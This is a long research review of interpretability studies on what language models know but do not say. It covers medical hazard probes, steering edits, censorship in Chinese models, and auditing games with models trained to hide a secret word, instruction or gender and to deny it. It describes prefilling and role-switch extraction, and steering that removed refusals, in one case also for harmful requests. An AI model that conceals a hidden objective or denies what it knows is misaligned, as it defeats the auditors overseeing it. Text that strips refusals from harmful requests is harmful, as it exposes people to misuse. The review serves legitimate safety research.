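The researchers averaged Qwen's activations over all input tokens and trained a probe at each of the 28 layers to predict the physicians' verdict. The probe at layer 23 had the highest AUC on messages outside its training data. They subtracted the replies' 45.1% from the probe's 98.2% and reported a gap of 53 percentage points.

These two figures are not in the same unit. An AUC depends only on ranking, while a detection rate is the share of hazards above one particular cut-off. Six invented messages show how far the two can differ:

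| Message | Hazard? | Risk score | Flagged above 0.5? | Flagged above 0.25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swollen face after a new antibiotic | Yes | 0.8 | Yes | Yes |
| Chest pain since last night | Yes | 0.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Child given a double dose | Yes | 0.4 | No | Yes |
| Aspirin taken with a blood thinner | Yes | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Request for a repeat prescription | No | 0.2 | No | No |
| Question about opening hours | No | 0.1 | No | No |

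Every hazard scores higher than every harmless message, so the AUC is 1. A cut-off of 0.5 detects 50% of the hazards, and subtracting that rate from the AUC gives a gap of 50 points. But both numbers come from the same scores, so the gap does not show hidden knowledge. Lowering the cut-off to 0.25 removes the gap without changing the scores.

The probe and the replies should be compared on the same measure. The probe classified 385 of the 400 messages correctly (96%) and the replies 281 (70%), a difference of 26 points. Even if all 15 of the probe's errors were missed hazards, it caught 129 of the 144 hazards (90%). The replies caught 45% under the original grading and 73% under the refined one. The gap in detection is therefore at least 17 points, and how much larger it is depends mostly on the grading.

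It is less certain that the probe detected the model's own judgement of danger. Most of the hazards came from the physician's messages and most of the harmless cases from real patients. A classifier that labelled every message by the physician hazardous and every other message harmless would be right for 320 of the 400 messages (80%), which is more than the replies got right. This cannot explain all of the probe's 96%, but it could explain much of its advantage. A probe at the first layer already had an AUC of 0.96, so most of the answer can probably be predicted from the words of a message, before the model has done much processing. Comparing a probe with a classifier that uses only the words of the physician's messages, and testing both on those messages alone, would show how much the activations add.

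### Four attempts to correct the replies

The researchers tried four editing methods. One used a different model, Steerling-8B from Guide Labs, whose computation passes through a layer of 33,732 named medical concepts. Each concept has a strength between 0 and 1, which a user can overwrite. For each message, the researchers overwrote the strengths of the 20 concepts most closely associated with the message's type of hazard.

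For Qwen, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as a combination of many separate features. They found 3,695 features at layer 14 associated with hazards. They then set each of the top 20 to its average strength when Qwen caught a hazard, or to twice that.

The remaining two methods were nearly the same. In both, the researchers subtracted Qwen's average activations for missed hazards from its average for caught ones, then added the resulting direction to the last token's activations. One method did this at layer 23, where the probe worked best, and the other at layer 22, which the researchers chose with the logit lens. The logit lens converts a layer's activations into scores for every token in the vocabulary, as if that layer were the last. At layer 22, the ranks of words such as "911" and "ambulance" differed most between caught and missed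 hazards.

The table shows how many missed hazards each edit corrected and how many caught hazards it made the model stop flagging. The last column gives the same two counts for a random edit of the same kind and strength, where the researchers ran one.

| Edit | Corrected | Broken | Random edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling: 20 concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26 and 29 |
| Qwen: 20 features strengthened | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 and 0 |
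| Qwen: direction at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | |
| Qwen: direction at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | |
| Qwen: direction at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 7 and 7 |
| Qwen: direction at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | |

Steerling's result is little evidence about hidden knowledge. Setting hazard concepts to zero should make a model less likely to flag a hazard, yet it corrected some misses, and editing random concepts corrected more. Almost all the concepts (99.92%) had strengths below 0.01, so there was little in that layer to edit. Before any edit, Steerling flagged 35% of hazards and 30% of harmless messages, so it could hardly distinguish them. The researchers did not use a probe to test whether the two could be distinguished from its activations.

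The researchers suggest that changing Qwen's features had no effect at all because later layers compensated. The edit may also never have been applied, since replacing activations with an autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction would normally change at least a few replies. In the layer 23 test, even a random direction changed 14 verdicts.

Only the strong pushes at layers 22 and 23 fixed clearly more misses than they caused. At strength 5 on layer 23, the net gain was 10 hazards, while a random direction produced a net loss of 6, so the direction probably mattered. But the researchers counted new misses only among hazards Qwen had originally caught. An edit that made the model recommend a doctor to everyone would also score well on this measure, even though it would raise many more false alarms.

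The grading affects these results too. The researchers argue that its errors apply equally before and after an edit, so they do not bias the comparison. But they also used the grading to label hazards "caught" or "missed" when they computed the direction. If about half of the misses were third-person warnings, the direction may partly reflect the difference between "call your doctor" and "contact the patient's provider", and some of the 19 corrections could be only changes in wording.

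### Why a readable property can be hard to edit

A probe can work by detecting a pattern that merely accompanies a property, but an edit works only if later layers use what it changes. Even when they do, the best direction for reading the property may be a poor one for editing it. Suppose one activation equals a message's urgency plus its length, and another equals its length alone. A routine message of length 3 has activations (3, 3), and an urgent one of the same length has (4, 3). A probe can recover urgency exactly by subtracting the second activation from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). Adding those weights to the routine message's activations gives (4, 2), which also changes the length. Adding (1, 0), the difference between the two messages, gives (4, 3) and changes only the urgency.

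Real models show the same difference. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models, allowing each direction the same side effect on unrelated text. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for editing was closer to the difference between the averages than the best direction for reading was.

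The difference between averages can also fail. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma 2 2B about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A probe separated the two perfectly from layer 5 onwards. But adding the difference between the two averages made the model refuse less often and invent more answers. The direction that did produce refusals was about 83 degrees away from one that detected invented names. For a simpler behaviour, wrapping data in code-block marks, a single direction both detected it and switched it off every time.

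A direction can also carry information that the model needs. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) studied medical exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. None of 29 ways of adding a direction reliably raised the model's accuracy. The direction for these failures overlapped heavily with a general direction for correct answers, and steering with the shared part lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. A programming error is unlikely, because the same code successfully steered refusals. However, the probe in this study was much weaker than the one for hazards. It was right 71.6% of the time, compared with 66.7% for always giving the more common answer.

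### Unused information, the wrong edit or a high threshold

One explanation for Qwen's misses is that the model registers a hazard while reading but does not use that information when it writes. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 60 medical cases and three other models. On the patient's text, probes identified emergencies with AUCs of 0.95 to 1.00. At the last token before a multiple-choice answer, the AUC was 0.87 for Gemma 3 4B, 0.84 for the larger Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 for Qwen3-8B, which is close to chance. The probe in the hazard study averaged over the whole input, so it could have scored high even if the information faded before the answer.

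The model may still use information that fades at one token. Qwen3-8B chose an acceptable level of care in 45 of the 60 cases, so information about the patient's condition must have reached its answer by a route the probe did not detect.

Research on tool use supports the same explanation. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained one probe to detect whether a model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call one. In late layers at the last token, the two probes' directions were almost perpendicular, so moving activations along one would hardly change the other probe's output. In most mistakes, the first probe identified the need correctly but the model did not act on it.

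Alternatively, the model may use the information, and the researchers may have edited the wrong thing. The direction they used separated caught hazards from missed ones, and it was about 60 degrees away from the direction that separated hazardous messages from harmless ones. They also read activations from every token but steered only at the last one. They may have chosen the wrong layer too, since *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* finds that the best layer for steering can come well before the best layer for detection.

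A better-designed edit can work on some tasks. In *ASA*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied a small Qwen model that often failed to call a tool even when a probe detected that it needed one. They added a direction when the probe gave a high probability that a tool was needed, and subtracted it when the probability was low. The model's F1, a score that penalises both missed and needless calls, rose from 0.18 to 0.50, and false calls fell from 15% to 5%. Calling a tool may be easier to control than a page of medical advice because it is a single choice near the start of a reply.

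The model may also rank the messages well but require too much evidence before it recommends action, like the model in the logic test whose threshold was in the wrong place. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, found signs of this when they examined a report that ChatGPT Health had caught only 48% of emergencies. They asked GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind the service, and several other models for the probability that each patient needed emergency care. The probabilities ranked the cases with AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99. When they told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as serious as a needless referral, it caught roughly 50% more emergencies.

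Yamin and colleagues note that the threshold does not fully explain the missed emergencies, because ChatGPT Health caught fewer than could be caught using GPT-5-mini's probabilities at the same false-alarm rate. This objection is stronger for Qwen 2.5. If it had applied a high threshold to a ranking as good as the probe's, it would have missed many hazards but raised almost no false alarms, whereas it raised 40 by the original grading.

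Asking Qwen 2.5 for the probability of a hazard in each message would help decide between these explanations. If its stated probabilities ranked the messages about as well as the probe did, the information would be reaching its output, and a different prompt or threshold might correct many of the misses. If they ranked the messages much worse, changing the threshold could not make the model detect hazards as well as the probe.

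## Censored political history in Chinese models

The medical study did not show whether Qwen 2.5 could have stated the hazards that a probe found in its activations. Political censorship gives more direct evidence of a gap, because a censored model sometimes states facts it contradicts in other answers. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, asked two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Across ten ordinary answers to each question, the smaller model correctly stated 26.5% of the reference facts. After the researchers trained it on conversations unrelated to these subjects, it stated 73.2%.

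*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the censorship to Chinese law, including the 2017 Cybersecurity Law and 2020 rules on online content, which require companies to filter content and penalise those that do not. Casademunt and colleagues ran the two Qwen3 models from their published weights, without the filters a company can apply to a chatbot's input and output, so the censorship must come from the models' training.

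This section compares a model's answers in an ordinary chat with evidence of what it knows. Most of that evidence is what the same model states when researchers change its prompt or weights, rather than what they read from its activations. Earlier tests of such methods mostly used models that researchers had trained to hide a secret, and a habit trained for an experiment may be easier to find than one that a company trained into its product.

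### Ninety questions and their reference facts

GPT-5.2 wrote 80 questions on each of 12 sensitive topics, including Taiwan, the Dalai Lama and the Great Leap Forward. Qwen3-32B answered each question five times, and another model scored the accuracy of its answers from 0 to 100. The researchers selected 100 questions with low average scores, limiting how many came from each topic. They used 10 to tune their techniques and the other 90 as the test.

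When the questions were selected, a refusal scored 50 and a false answer close to 0, so questions that the model answered falsely were more likely to be included than ones that it always refused. The test's error rates therefore don't show how often Qwen3 misleads people about Chinese politics in general. But the selection doesn't inflate the improvements, because the researchers measured the models' ordinary performance on new answers to the same 90 questions.

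To collect the reference facts, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, which does not have this censorship, answer each question 20 times. Other models split these answers into single claims, merged duplicates and checked whether each claim was true. The researchers kept the claims that appeared at least three times, which left more than 1,500. For a question about the 2008 detention of the dissident Liu Xiaobo, the facts include that he helped draft Charter 08, a manifesto for political reform, and that Czechoslovakia's Charter 77 inspired it.

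Each model answered every test question ten times. Google's Gemini 3 Flash identified refusals, scored the remaining answers from 0 to 100 for honesty, based on accuracy and completeness, and recorded whether each answer stated, left out or contradicted each reference fact. The researchers also pooled the ten answers, so that a fact stated in three answers and contradicted in one counted as stated, while a fact stated in two and contradicted in five counted as contradicted.

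One question was about how the authorities treated Liu's relatives and associates after he won the Nobel Peace Prize. One of Qwen3-32B's ordinary answers denied that they had faced any special restrictions and contradicted 14 reference facts. Another, in the same format, stated ten of the facts and contradicted none.

### What made the models more truthful

The researchers tested eight techniques, and three worked most reliably. In one, they put the question into an ordinary document instead of a chat and had the model continue the text. In another, they placed 16 of the model's own truthful answers to unrelated questions before the test question. In the third, they fine-tuned the model on conversations in which a user asks whether the assistant's last reply was honest and the assistant answers truthfully.

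The table shows the percentage of reference facts that each model stated over ten answers. GPT-4.1 mini stated 97.8%.

| Model | Ordinary chat | Text outside the chat format | Truthful examples | Honesty fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68.8 | 85.1 | 85.9 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 26.5 | 60.9 | 49.7 | 73.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.1 | 86.7 | 92.0 | not tested |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3 | 91.7 | 87.4 | not tested |
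| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5 | 80.5 | 67.2 | not tested |

The last three models are far larger than the first two, so the gap also occurs in large models. Because of their size, the researchers tried only the two techniques that need no access to the weights on them.

Single answers improved too, but less evenly, and no technique eliminated false answers. The share of Qwen3-32B's answers that contradicted at least one fact fell from 36.6% to 16.9% outside the chat format and to 20.7% with truthful examples. For DeepSeek-R1, it fell from 37.6% to 5.6% and 13.1%, respectively. The smaller Qwen3 model stated more facts with truthful examples, but the share of its answers that contradicted a fact rose from 45.4% to 48.4%.

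Telling the models to be truthful did little to make them more honest. The best instruction for the smaller model, to act as a neutral encyclopedia, barely changed the share of facts it stated and doubled its refusals from 17.6% to 35.4%. Letting the models reason before answering did not make them noticeably more honest either.

### Where the recovered facts came from

The material used in these techniques did not cover the censored topics, so the facts had to come from what the model had already learned. For example, a conversation about whether a language coach gave honest advice can change how a model answers, but it cannot teach the model that Charter 77 inspired Charter 08. Casademunt and colleagues also used examples and training data written by Qwen models, so the facts could not have come from a Western model's answers.

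A model could still guess some of the facts. Someone who knew only that Liu was an imprisoned dissident might suppose that the police watched his family, and that guess would match several reference facts. The transcripts include invented details of this kind. For example, a version of Qwen3-32B that the researchers had steered towards truthfulness named Liu's wife as Liu Xiaoyu instead of Liu Xia. The grader still counted nine reference facts as stated and none as contradicted, although it gave the answer an honesty score of only 20. The fact counts therefore overstate what the models know, but the models are unlikely to have guessed facts as specific as the link between the two charters.

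It is less clear that the techniques worked by making the models more honest. Examples of ordinary chat unrelated to truthfulness also raised honesty scores noticeably. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a standard set of instructions and answers, helped too, but not when DeepSeek-V3.2 had rewritten the answers. The researchers suggest that the original answers may have moved the models towards non-Chinese values, and that a long prompt may weaken the effect of censorship training. Either would explain how the models could state the facts without becoming more truthful in general.

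### The models as judges of their own answers

The researchers also tested whether a model could recognise its own false answers. They labelled an answer truthful if it had an honesty score above 50, stated more than half of the reference facts and contradicted none. They labelled it untruthful if it scored 50 or less and stated no more than half of the facts. They excluded answers that met neither definition.

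In one version of the test, the researchers told the model that the answer was another model's and asked whether it was accurate, unbiased and not evasive. In the other, they continued the original conversation and asked the model whether its last reply contained inaccurate or biased statements. The table gives balanced accuracy (the average of the percentages of untruthful answers flagged and truthful answers accepted), on which guessing scores 50%.

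| Judge | Qwen3-32B's answers | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 91.8% | 96.3% |
| The same model, judging the answer as another's | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| The same model, asked to confess | 75.3% | 34.4% |
| Probe on the model's activations | 71.3% | 82.7% |

Qwen3-32B judged its own answers almost as well as GPT-4.1 mini did. It flagged 95.5% of its untruthful answers, but also 29.0% of its truthful ones. The 29.0% figure is uncertain by about nine percentage points because Qwen3-32B gave so few truthful answers.

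Asking the smaller model to confess was worse than guessing at identifying untruthful answers. The model reported a problem with 51.6% of its truthful answers and only 20.5% of its untruthful ones. The wording may have contributed, because the confession question asked about inaccurate statements and not about evasion. If a model changed the subject without saying anything false, it could correctly deny having made an inaccurate statement, but its answer would still be labeled "untruthful". However, both models received the same question, so the wording alone does not explain why confession worked for only one of them.

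A model can also reject a censored answer without knowing the facts. Many of the false answers contain official phrases, such as a government "always committed" to protecting religious freedom, and the judging question covers bias and evasion as well as accuracy. A model that recognised propaganda by its style would do well. The self-judgements are therefore weaker evidence of specific knowledge than the facts the models stated themselves.

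*Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) compares a model's scores for true and false statements of similar length and tone, which reduces the effect of style. An 8-billion-parameter model scored the true statement that the Chinese government sent troops against civilian protesters in 1989 well above three false ones, with a margin of 17.96. But for the true statement that China censors discussion of the massacre, the margin was −17.56, meaning that a false alternative scored higher.

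### What the truth probes detected

Casademunt and colleagues trained linear probes on 306 pairs of short conversations. In each pair, the assistant made the same true statement, such as that the blue whale is the world's largest mammal, but the user had told it to be accurate in one conversation and inaccurate in the other. Each probe learned to distinguish the two from the model's activations during the statement. They then set its threshold so that it flagged only 1% of ordinary chat replies.

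On the censored questions, the probe flagged 85.7% of Qwen3-32B's untruthful answers and 43.0% of its truthful ones. For the smaller model, the figures were 68.7% and 3.2%. The researchers take this as further evidence that the models represent whether their censored statements are true. But both halves of each training pair contained the same statement, so the probe had no examples of false statements to learn from. It may have learned to detect when a model is following an instruction to deceive, or some feature of the text that goes with such instructions.

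The probes also did poorly on other tests of truth. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, their AUCs for separating true from false answers were 0.61 and 0.53. On answers to the ten tuning questions, both scored about 0.55, close to guessing. The ten-question sample was small, but these results make it hard to conclude from the probes' success on the 90 questions that they detect what the models know.

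Reliable labels for such probes are also hard to get. *Telling FIBS* (2026), another study of deception probes, also uses questions that Chinese models censor. Its labels come from a language model that sees only the question and the final answer. That is enough to identify a misleading answer, but not to determine whether the model that wrote it knew the correct one.

### Recognising a topic and censoring it

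A probe can detect politically sensitive questions without detecting censorship. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, trained probes on nine models to separate 24 sensitive prompts from 24 matched ones. Every probe scored 100% on its training prompts, but so did probes trained on randomly shuffled labels. Each probe is a weighted sum of a model's activations, and with thousands of activations per prompt, it can fit any labelling of 48 prompts.

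When Frank tested the probes on topics left out of their training, they were right 94% to 100% of the time at each model's best layer, while probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance. The models therefore represent political sensitivity. But the probes also scored 99% on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, as high as on most of the Chinese models, so recognising a sensitive topic does not by itself make a model censor it.

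A model can also treat the same topic differently depending on the language of the question. GLM-Z1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, answered all 32 sensitive questions accurately in English, but refused some of them in Chinese and gave slanted answers to others. Translating a question doesn't add the missing facts, so the English answers are good evidence that the model had the information.

Frank then removed the direction for political sensitivity from four models' activations. In three of them, including Phi-4-mini, human raters judged 17 of 32 answers accurate after the edit, up from 15, and evasive answers fell from six to four. Frank describes the edit as removing censorship, which suggests a much larger change.

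In Qwen3-8B, the same kind of edit stopped the refusals but damaged the answers. Of 96 answers, 1% were accurate and 39% described the wrong event, in some cases Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. Frank infers that this model's political direction also encodes facts about the topic. Some edits were also strong enough to make the text incoherent, which may explain part of the damage. Under either explanation, the model may still know a fact that the edit fails to recover.

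Counting refusals would miss much of the censorship. On 16 sensitive questions in Chinese, Qwen3-8B refused four, while the newer Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B refused none. But an AI judge scored the newer models' answers 5 out of 5 for alignment with official narratives. Frank found that AI judges detect political evasion two to three times as often as people do, so the exact score is doubtful, but the answers clearly did not become more neutral as refusals disappeared.

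### Steering away from refusals

In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) found another form of censorship in small models that DeepSeek made by training Qwen models on the outputs of its reasoning model, R1. These models normally write out their reasoning before answering. They left the reasoning section empty on 60% to 75% of 1,455 politically sensitive prompts, but on no more than about 5% of harmful prompts and 3% of harmless ones. Cyberey and Evans call this "thought suppression". In about a third or more of their replies to the sensitive prompts, the models skipped the reasoning but did not refuse, and these answers tended to follow the Chinese government's position.

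Models trained on R1's outputs differ in how much they censor. Casademunt and colleagues left out a version based on Meta's Llama because it produced far fewer falsehoods than R1. They suggest this is because the original Llama was uncensored. Some of the censorship in the models that Cyberey and Evans studied may therefore have come from Qwen.

Cyberey and Evans found a direction in the activations that predicted whether a model would skip its reasoning. When they steered the 7-billion-parameter model away from it, the model reasoned more often and listed reasons why the Tiananmen protests are taboo in China. Its answer about Taiwan changed with the strength of the steering, from the official One-China position to an acknowledgement that the issue is complex, and finally to a statement that Taiwan is an independent nation. This gradual change suggests that strong steering can create a new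 position instead of revealing an existing one.

In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) used a broader definition of refusal that included evasive and state-aligned answers. By this measure, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model refused 92% of 340 sensitive prompts. They computed the difference between the model's average activations for refused and answered prompts, giving less weight to directions in which activations for answered prompts varied widely. Steering the model against the resulting direction at 16 layers reduced refusals to 24%. The model still refused 99% of a separate set of harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud.

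Two smaller models, with 4 billion parameters, did not keep this separation. In one, political refusals fell from 89% to 33%, but refusals of harmful requests also fell, from 99% to 55%. García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest that small models represent the two kinds of refusal in much the same way. Their results show that a model can be made to answer political questions, but the researchers did not check whether the new answers were accurate.

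Casademunt and colleagues measured both refusals and false statements in versions of the Qwen3 models from which other developers had removed a general direction for refusal. Refusals almost disappeared. The share of answers that contradicted a reference fact fell from 36.6% to 23.4% in the larger model but rose from 45.4% to 57.8% in the smaller one. Refusing and stating falsehoods seem to be partly separate behaviours, and a model can state more falsehoods once it stops refusing.

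### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

A model might refuse a question about Tiananmen because it represents the question as harmful, or because it has learned to refuse the topic without representing it as harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence that models' activations have separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Steering along the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the models' judgement of whether the request was harmful.

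Zhao and colleagues conclude that a model can internally represent a request as harmless and still refuse it. Political censorship might produce this kind of gap, but their evidence concerns safety training in general, not Chinese political topics. *HARC* (2026) also finds that the internal directions for harmfulness and refusal are separable, and reports that attacks meant to bypass safety training suppress both before the model begins its answer.

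Politics can affect refusals in models made outside China too. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) edited the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, an American model, to remove information about whether a prompt was political. Its refusals of politically sensitive prompts fell from 63% to 15%. They did not try this on a Chinese model. Fewer refusals do not mean better answers, and the same edit left Llama Guard 3, a model that screens prompts for safety, unable to produce any usable output.

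Because harmfulness and refusal are separate in the model, a monitor might be able to read the model's judgement of harm even when the model fails to refuse. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) tested this idea on 15 models by treating each model's own refusals as a detector. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and 5 of 100 harmless ones, while a monitor flags 95 of the harmful requests and 20 of the harmless ones. The monitor catches more harmful requests, but it also flags more harmless ones. For a fair comparison, its threshold must be raised until it flags only 5 harmless requests, and it may then catch no more than 90 harmful ones.

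In this comparison, the internal monitors did no better than the refusals. This is consistent with the steering results, because two directions can be distinct and still classify most requests in nearly the same way. But it means that, for ordinary harmful requests, a model's activations may reveal little about harm that its behaviour does not already show.

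## Models trained to use a secret and deny it

Casademunt and colleagues had to collect facts from another company's model and check them before they could show that censored models were withholding those facts. Researchers can avoid this step by planting the hidden knowledge themselves, since they then know the right answer and can count how often each detection method finds it. Cywiński and colleagues trained some models to assume that every user is a woman and others to assume that every user is a man. They trained both kinds to deny knowing the user's gender. When a small language model saw only a user's question about their gender and the trained model's reply, it guessed the gender correctly half the time, no better than chance. Information from inside the trained model raised this to 87%, and a method that used only text raised it to 98%.

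### A word, an instruction and a gender

The work began with a pilot in May 2025. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) trained 20 copies of Google's Gemma 2 9B to play a version of the party game Taboo. Each copy gave hints about one secret word, such as "smile", without saying it. The word appeared nowhere in the training conversations or the prompt, so the model had to infer it from the hints it was trained to give.

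The larger study in October kept this game and added two kinds of model. One, based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, receives an ordinary question with an instruction in Base64, a standard code that turns text into a string of letters and digits. The model follows the instruction but won't reveal it. In one training example, the instruction decodes to "deliver your message as a telegram", and the model uses short phrases separated by STOP to explain when the first smartphones appeared.

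For the gender models, the researchers used more capable language models to generate 500 examples in which users ask about themselves without mentioning their gender. In one example, which reflects a medical difference, a user asks how much iron they need. The female version learns to recommend 18 mg a day and the male version 8 mg. In another, which reflects a stereotype, a user asks how long they spend choosing clothes for an important event. The female version learns to answer that they probably spend a noticeable amount of time coordinating colours, and the male version that they spend just a few minutes.

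The researchers used another 150 examples to train the models to refuse when users asked about their own gender. To check that the models had still learned the secret, they gave them 400 questions with two possible answers, such as which sex chromosomes the user has. The original Gemma scored about the same as random guessing. The trained models scored about as well as the original Gemma did when its prompt stated the user's gender.

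This is good evidence that the models use an assumption about gender. In the studies of dialect and résumés, something in the text suggested the person's race, but here the user gives no clue and the model assumes the same gender for everyone. In one reply, a model denies having any information about the user's gender and says it cannot determine it from the conversation. The second claim is true, because the assumption comes from the model's weights.

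### The auditing game

In an auditing game, one team builds a model with a known problem and another tries to find it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that people cannot replay a game once they know the answer, and that there are too few experts for reliable statistics. Researchers therefore often use language models as auditors.

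Cywiński and colleagues used auditors smaller than the models they investigated, to imitate a future in which people must check systems more capable than their tools. The auditor sees one question, the model's reply and the output of one detection method. It gets one guess if the secret is a word or gender, and five if it is an instruction. GPT-4 scores how close in meaning the best of the five is to the real instruction.

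This test is also much easier than a real audit because the auditor knows what kind of secret to look for. An auditor choosing between "male" and "female", for example, already knows that the secret concerns gender.

### The logit lens

The medical study used the logit lens to choose a layer. The lens takes the step that normally converts the final layer's activations into token scores and applies it to an earlier layer. Each token has its own weights, and its score is the weighted sum of the activations. Suppose a middle layer has only two activations, 3 and 1, and the weights are (1, 0) for "gold", (0.5, 1) for "sorry" and (−1, 0.5) for "table". The scores are 3, 2.5 and −2.5, so the lens ranks "gold" first. This can work because every layer adds to the same running sum, so a middle layer's activations may already resemble the final layer's.

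In the pilot, while the model wrote its hints, the probability of "smile" peaked around layers 30 to 37, often at predictable words such as "a" or "the". The model never output the word. In the October study, a user asked for a clue from the model whose secret was "gold". Just before the reply, the lens ranked "gold" first and "Sorry" second, with forms of "gold" in Spanish, Turkish, Dutch and Chinese further down.

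When the researchers asked the model for hints, giving the auditor these lists raised its success rate from 42% to 84%. Lists from the original Gemma lowered the rate to 19%, so the useful information came from the secret-word training. But when the researchers demanded the word outright, the lens helped the auditor in only 4% of cases. The model can refuse such a demand without using the word, so the word may not appear in its activations.

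A variant of the method compares activations with the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the model's input. It tends to find the word the model is processing instead of the one it might produce next, which made it well suited to finding the hidden instruction. As Llama read the code, the variant showed a strong match for "demonstrate" at the characters that completed the word's encoding.

### Sparse autoencoders

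The pilot, like the medical study, used a sparse autoencoder. The pilot's autoencoder split activations into about 16,000 features. Such a network is trained to rebuild the activations accurately with only a few features active at a time, so each feature tends to respond to something specific. Researchers can describe a feature by examining the text that activates it.

Some features are active in almost any text and reveal little. Cywiński and colleagues therefore ranked features by

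score = average activation × log(1 / share of tokens on which the feature is active)

If a feature for questions has an average activation of 10 and is active on half of all tokens, its score is 10 × 0.69, or 6.9. A feature for gold with an average activation of 5 that is active on one token in 1,000 scores 5 × 6.9, or 34.5, so it ranks higher.

For the model with the secret word "gold", the top features included references to precious metals and chemical elements, but also terms related to yellow fever. For the gender models, the researchers read features at words such as "I" and "my" in the user's message. On ordinary questions, such as how to improve posture at a desk, descriptions of these features raised the auditor's success rate from 52% to 85%. With descriptions taken from the original Gemma, the rate was 50%.

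The auditor first removed features unrelated to gender but did not filter the logit lens lists this way, so the comparison between the two methods is uneven. Cywiński and colleagues conclude that word lists generally helped the auditor more than feature descriptions, but in their own results for gender, the feature descriptions helped more.

### Where text-only methods did better

The two most successful methods used the model's text rather than its activations. In one, called prefilling, the researchers write the beginning of the assistant's reply, such as "The gender I've concluded for you is:", and the model completes it. In the other, the researchers write a refusal by the assistant and the start of the user's next message, "For your information, I am:", and the model completes that message. Secrecy training applies mainly to the assistant's role, so it may have less effect when the model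 writes as someone else.

The table shows the results for direct questions about the secret. The word and gender columns give the percentage of correct guesses, and the instruction column gives the similarity score as a percentage.

| What the auditor received | Word | Instruction | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and reply only | 1 | 13 | 50 |
| Logit lens words | 4 | 21 | 66 |
| Words closest to the activations | 3 | 52 | 58 |
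| Autoencoder feature descriptions | 1 | 26 | 87 |
| Words closest to autoencoder features | 3 | 42 | 61 |
| Prefilled assistant reply | 4 | 96 | 95 |
| Model writing as the user | 7 | 97 | 98 |

The gender results average a male and a female version, so a method that always led to the same guess would score 50%. The 98% score is therefore strong evidence that the model can state its assumption. Neither adding random noise to the activations nor using a long prompt of examples in which an assistant reveals secrets helped much.

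The success of prefilling depended heavily on the wording. The researchers tried ten openings on a separate set of gender questions, and success ranged from 45% to 88%, averaging 59%. They chose the best opening by checking the results against the known answer. Someone looking for an unknown secret could not do this, so the 95% figure is optimistic. The researchers also tuned the internal methods, choosing the layer for the gender models by experiment.

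The low scores for the secret word partly result from how the researchers trained those models. With a prefilled reply, the "gold" model often produced a wrong word, such as "secret". When the researchers also asked for the word in another language, the model revealed it far more often. The training had apparently suppressed the English token "gold" but not the concept.

Text-only methods had also done well in the pilot, where Cywiński and colleagues gave the hints to another language model. It guessed the word at least once in ten attempts for 95% of the secret-word models. The same figure was 35% for the logit lens's first choice and 75% for its top five. A good hint is meant to give the word away, so this result is little evidence of how well text-only methods would find secrets that a model doesn't have to hint at.

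*Activation Oracles* later narrowed the gap by training models to answer questions about another model's activations. On direct questions about the secret word, these oracles reached 21%, higher than any method in the table. They reached 59% for the hidden instruction, still far below the 97% from text alone. The oracles had never been trained on activations from a fine-tuned model, so they had not simply learned to recognise these secrets.

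### A model with a hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues built a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective, a much more complex secret than a single word or gender. They first trained the model on invented documents about a supposed University of Oxford study, which said that all reward models share 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and conceal this. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) used the model as a test.

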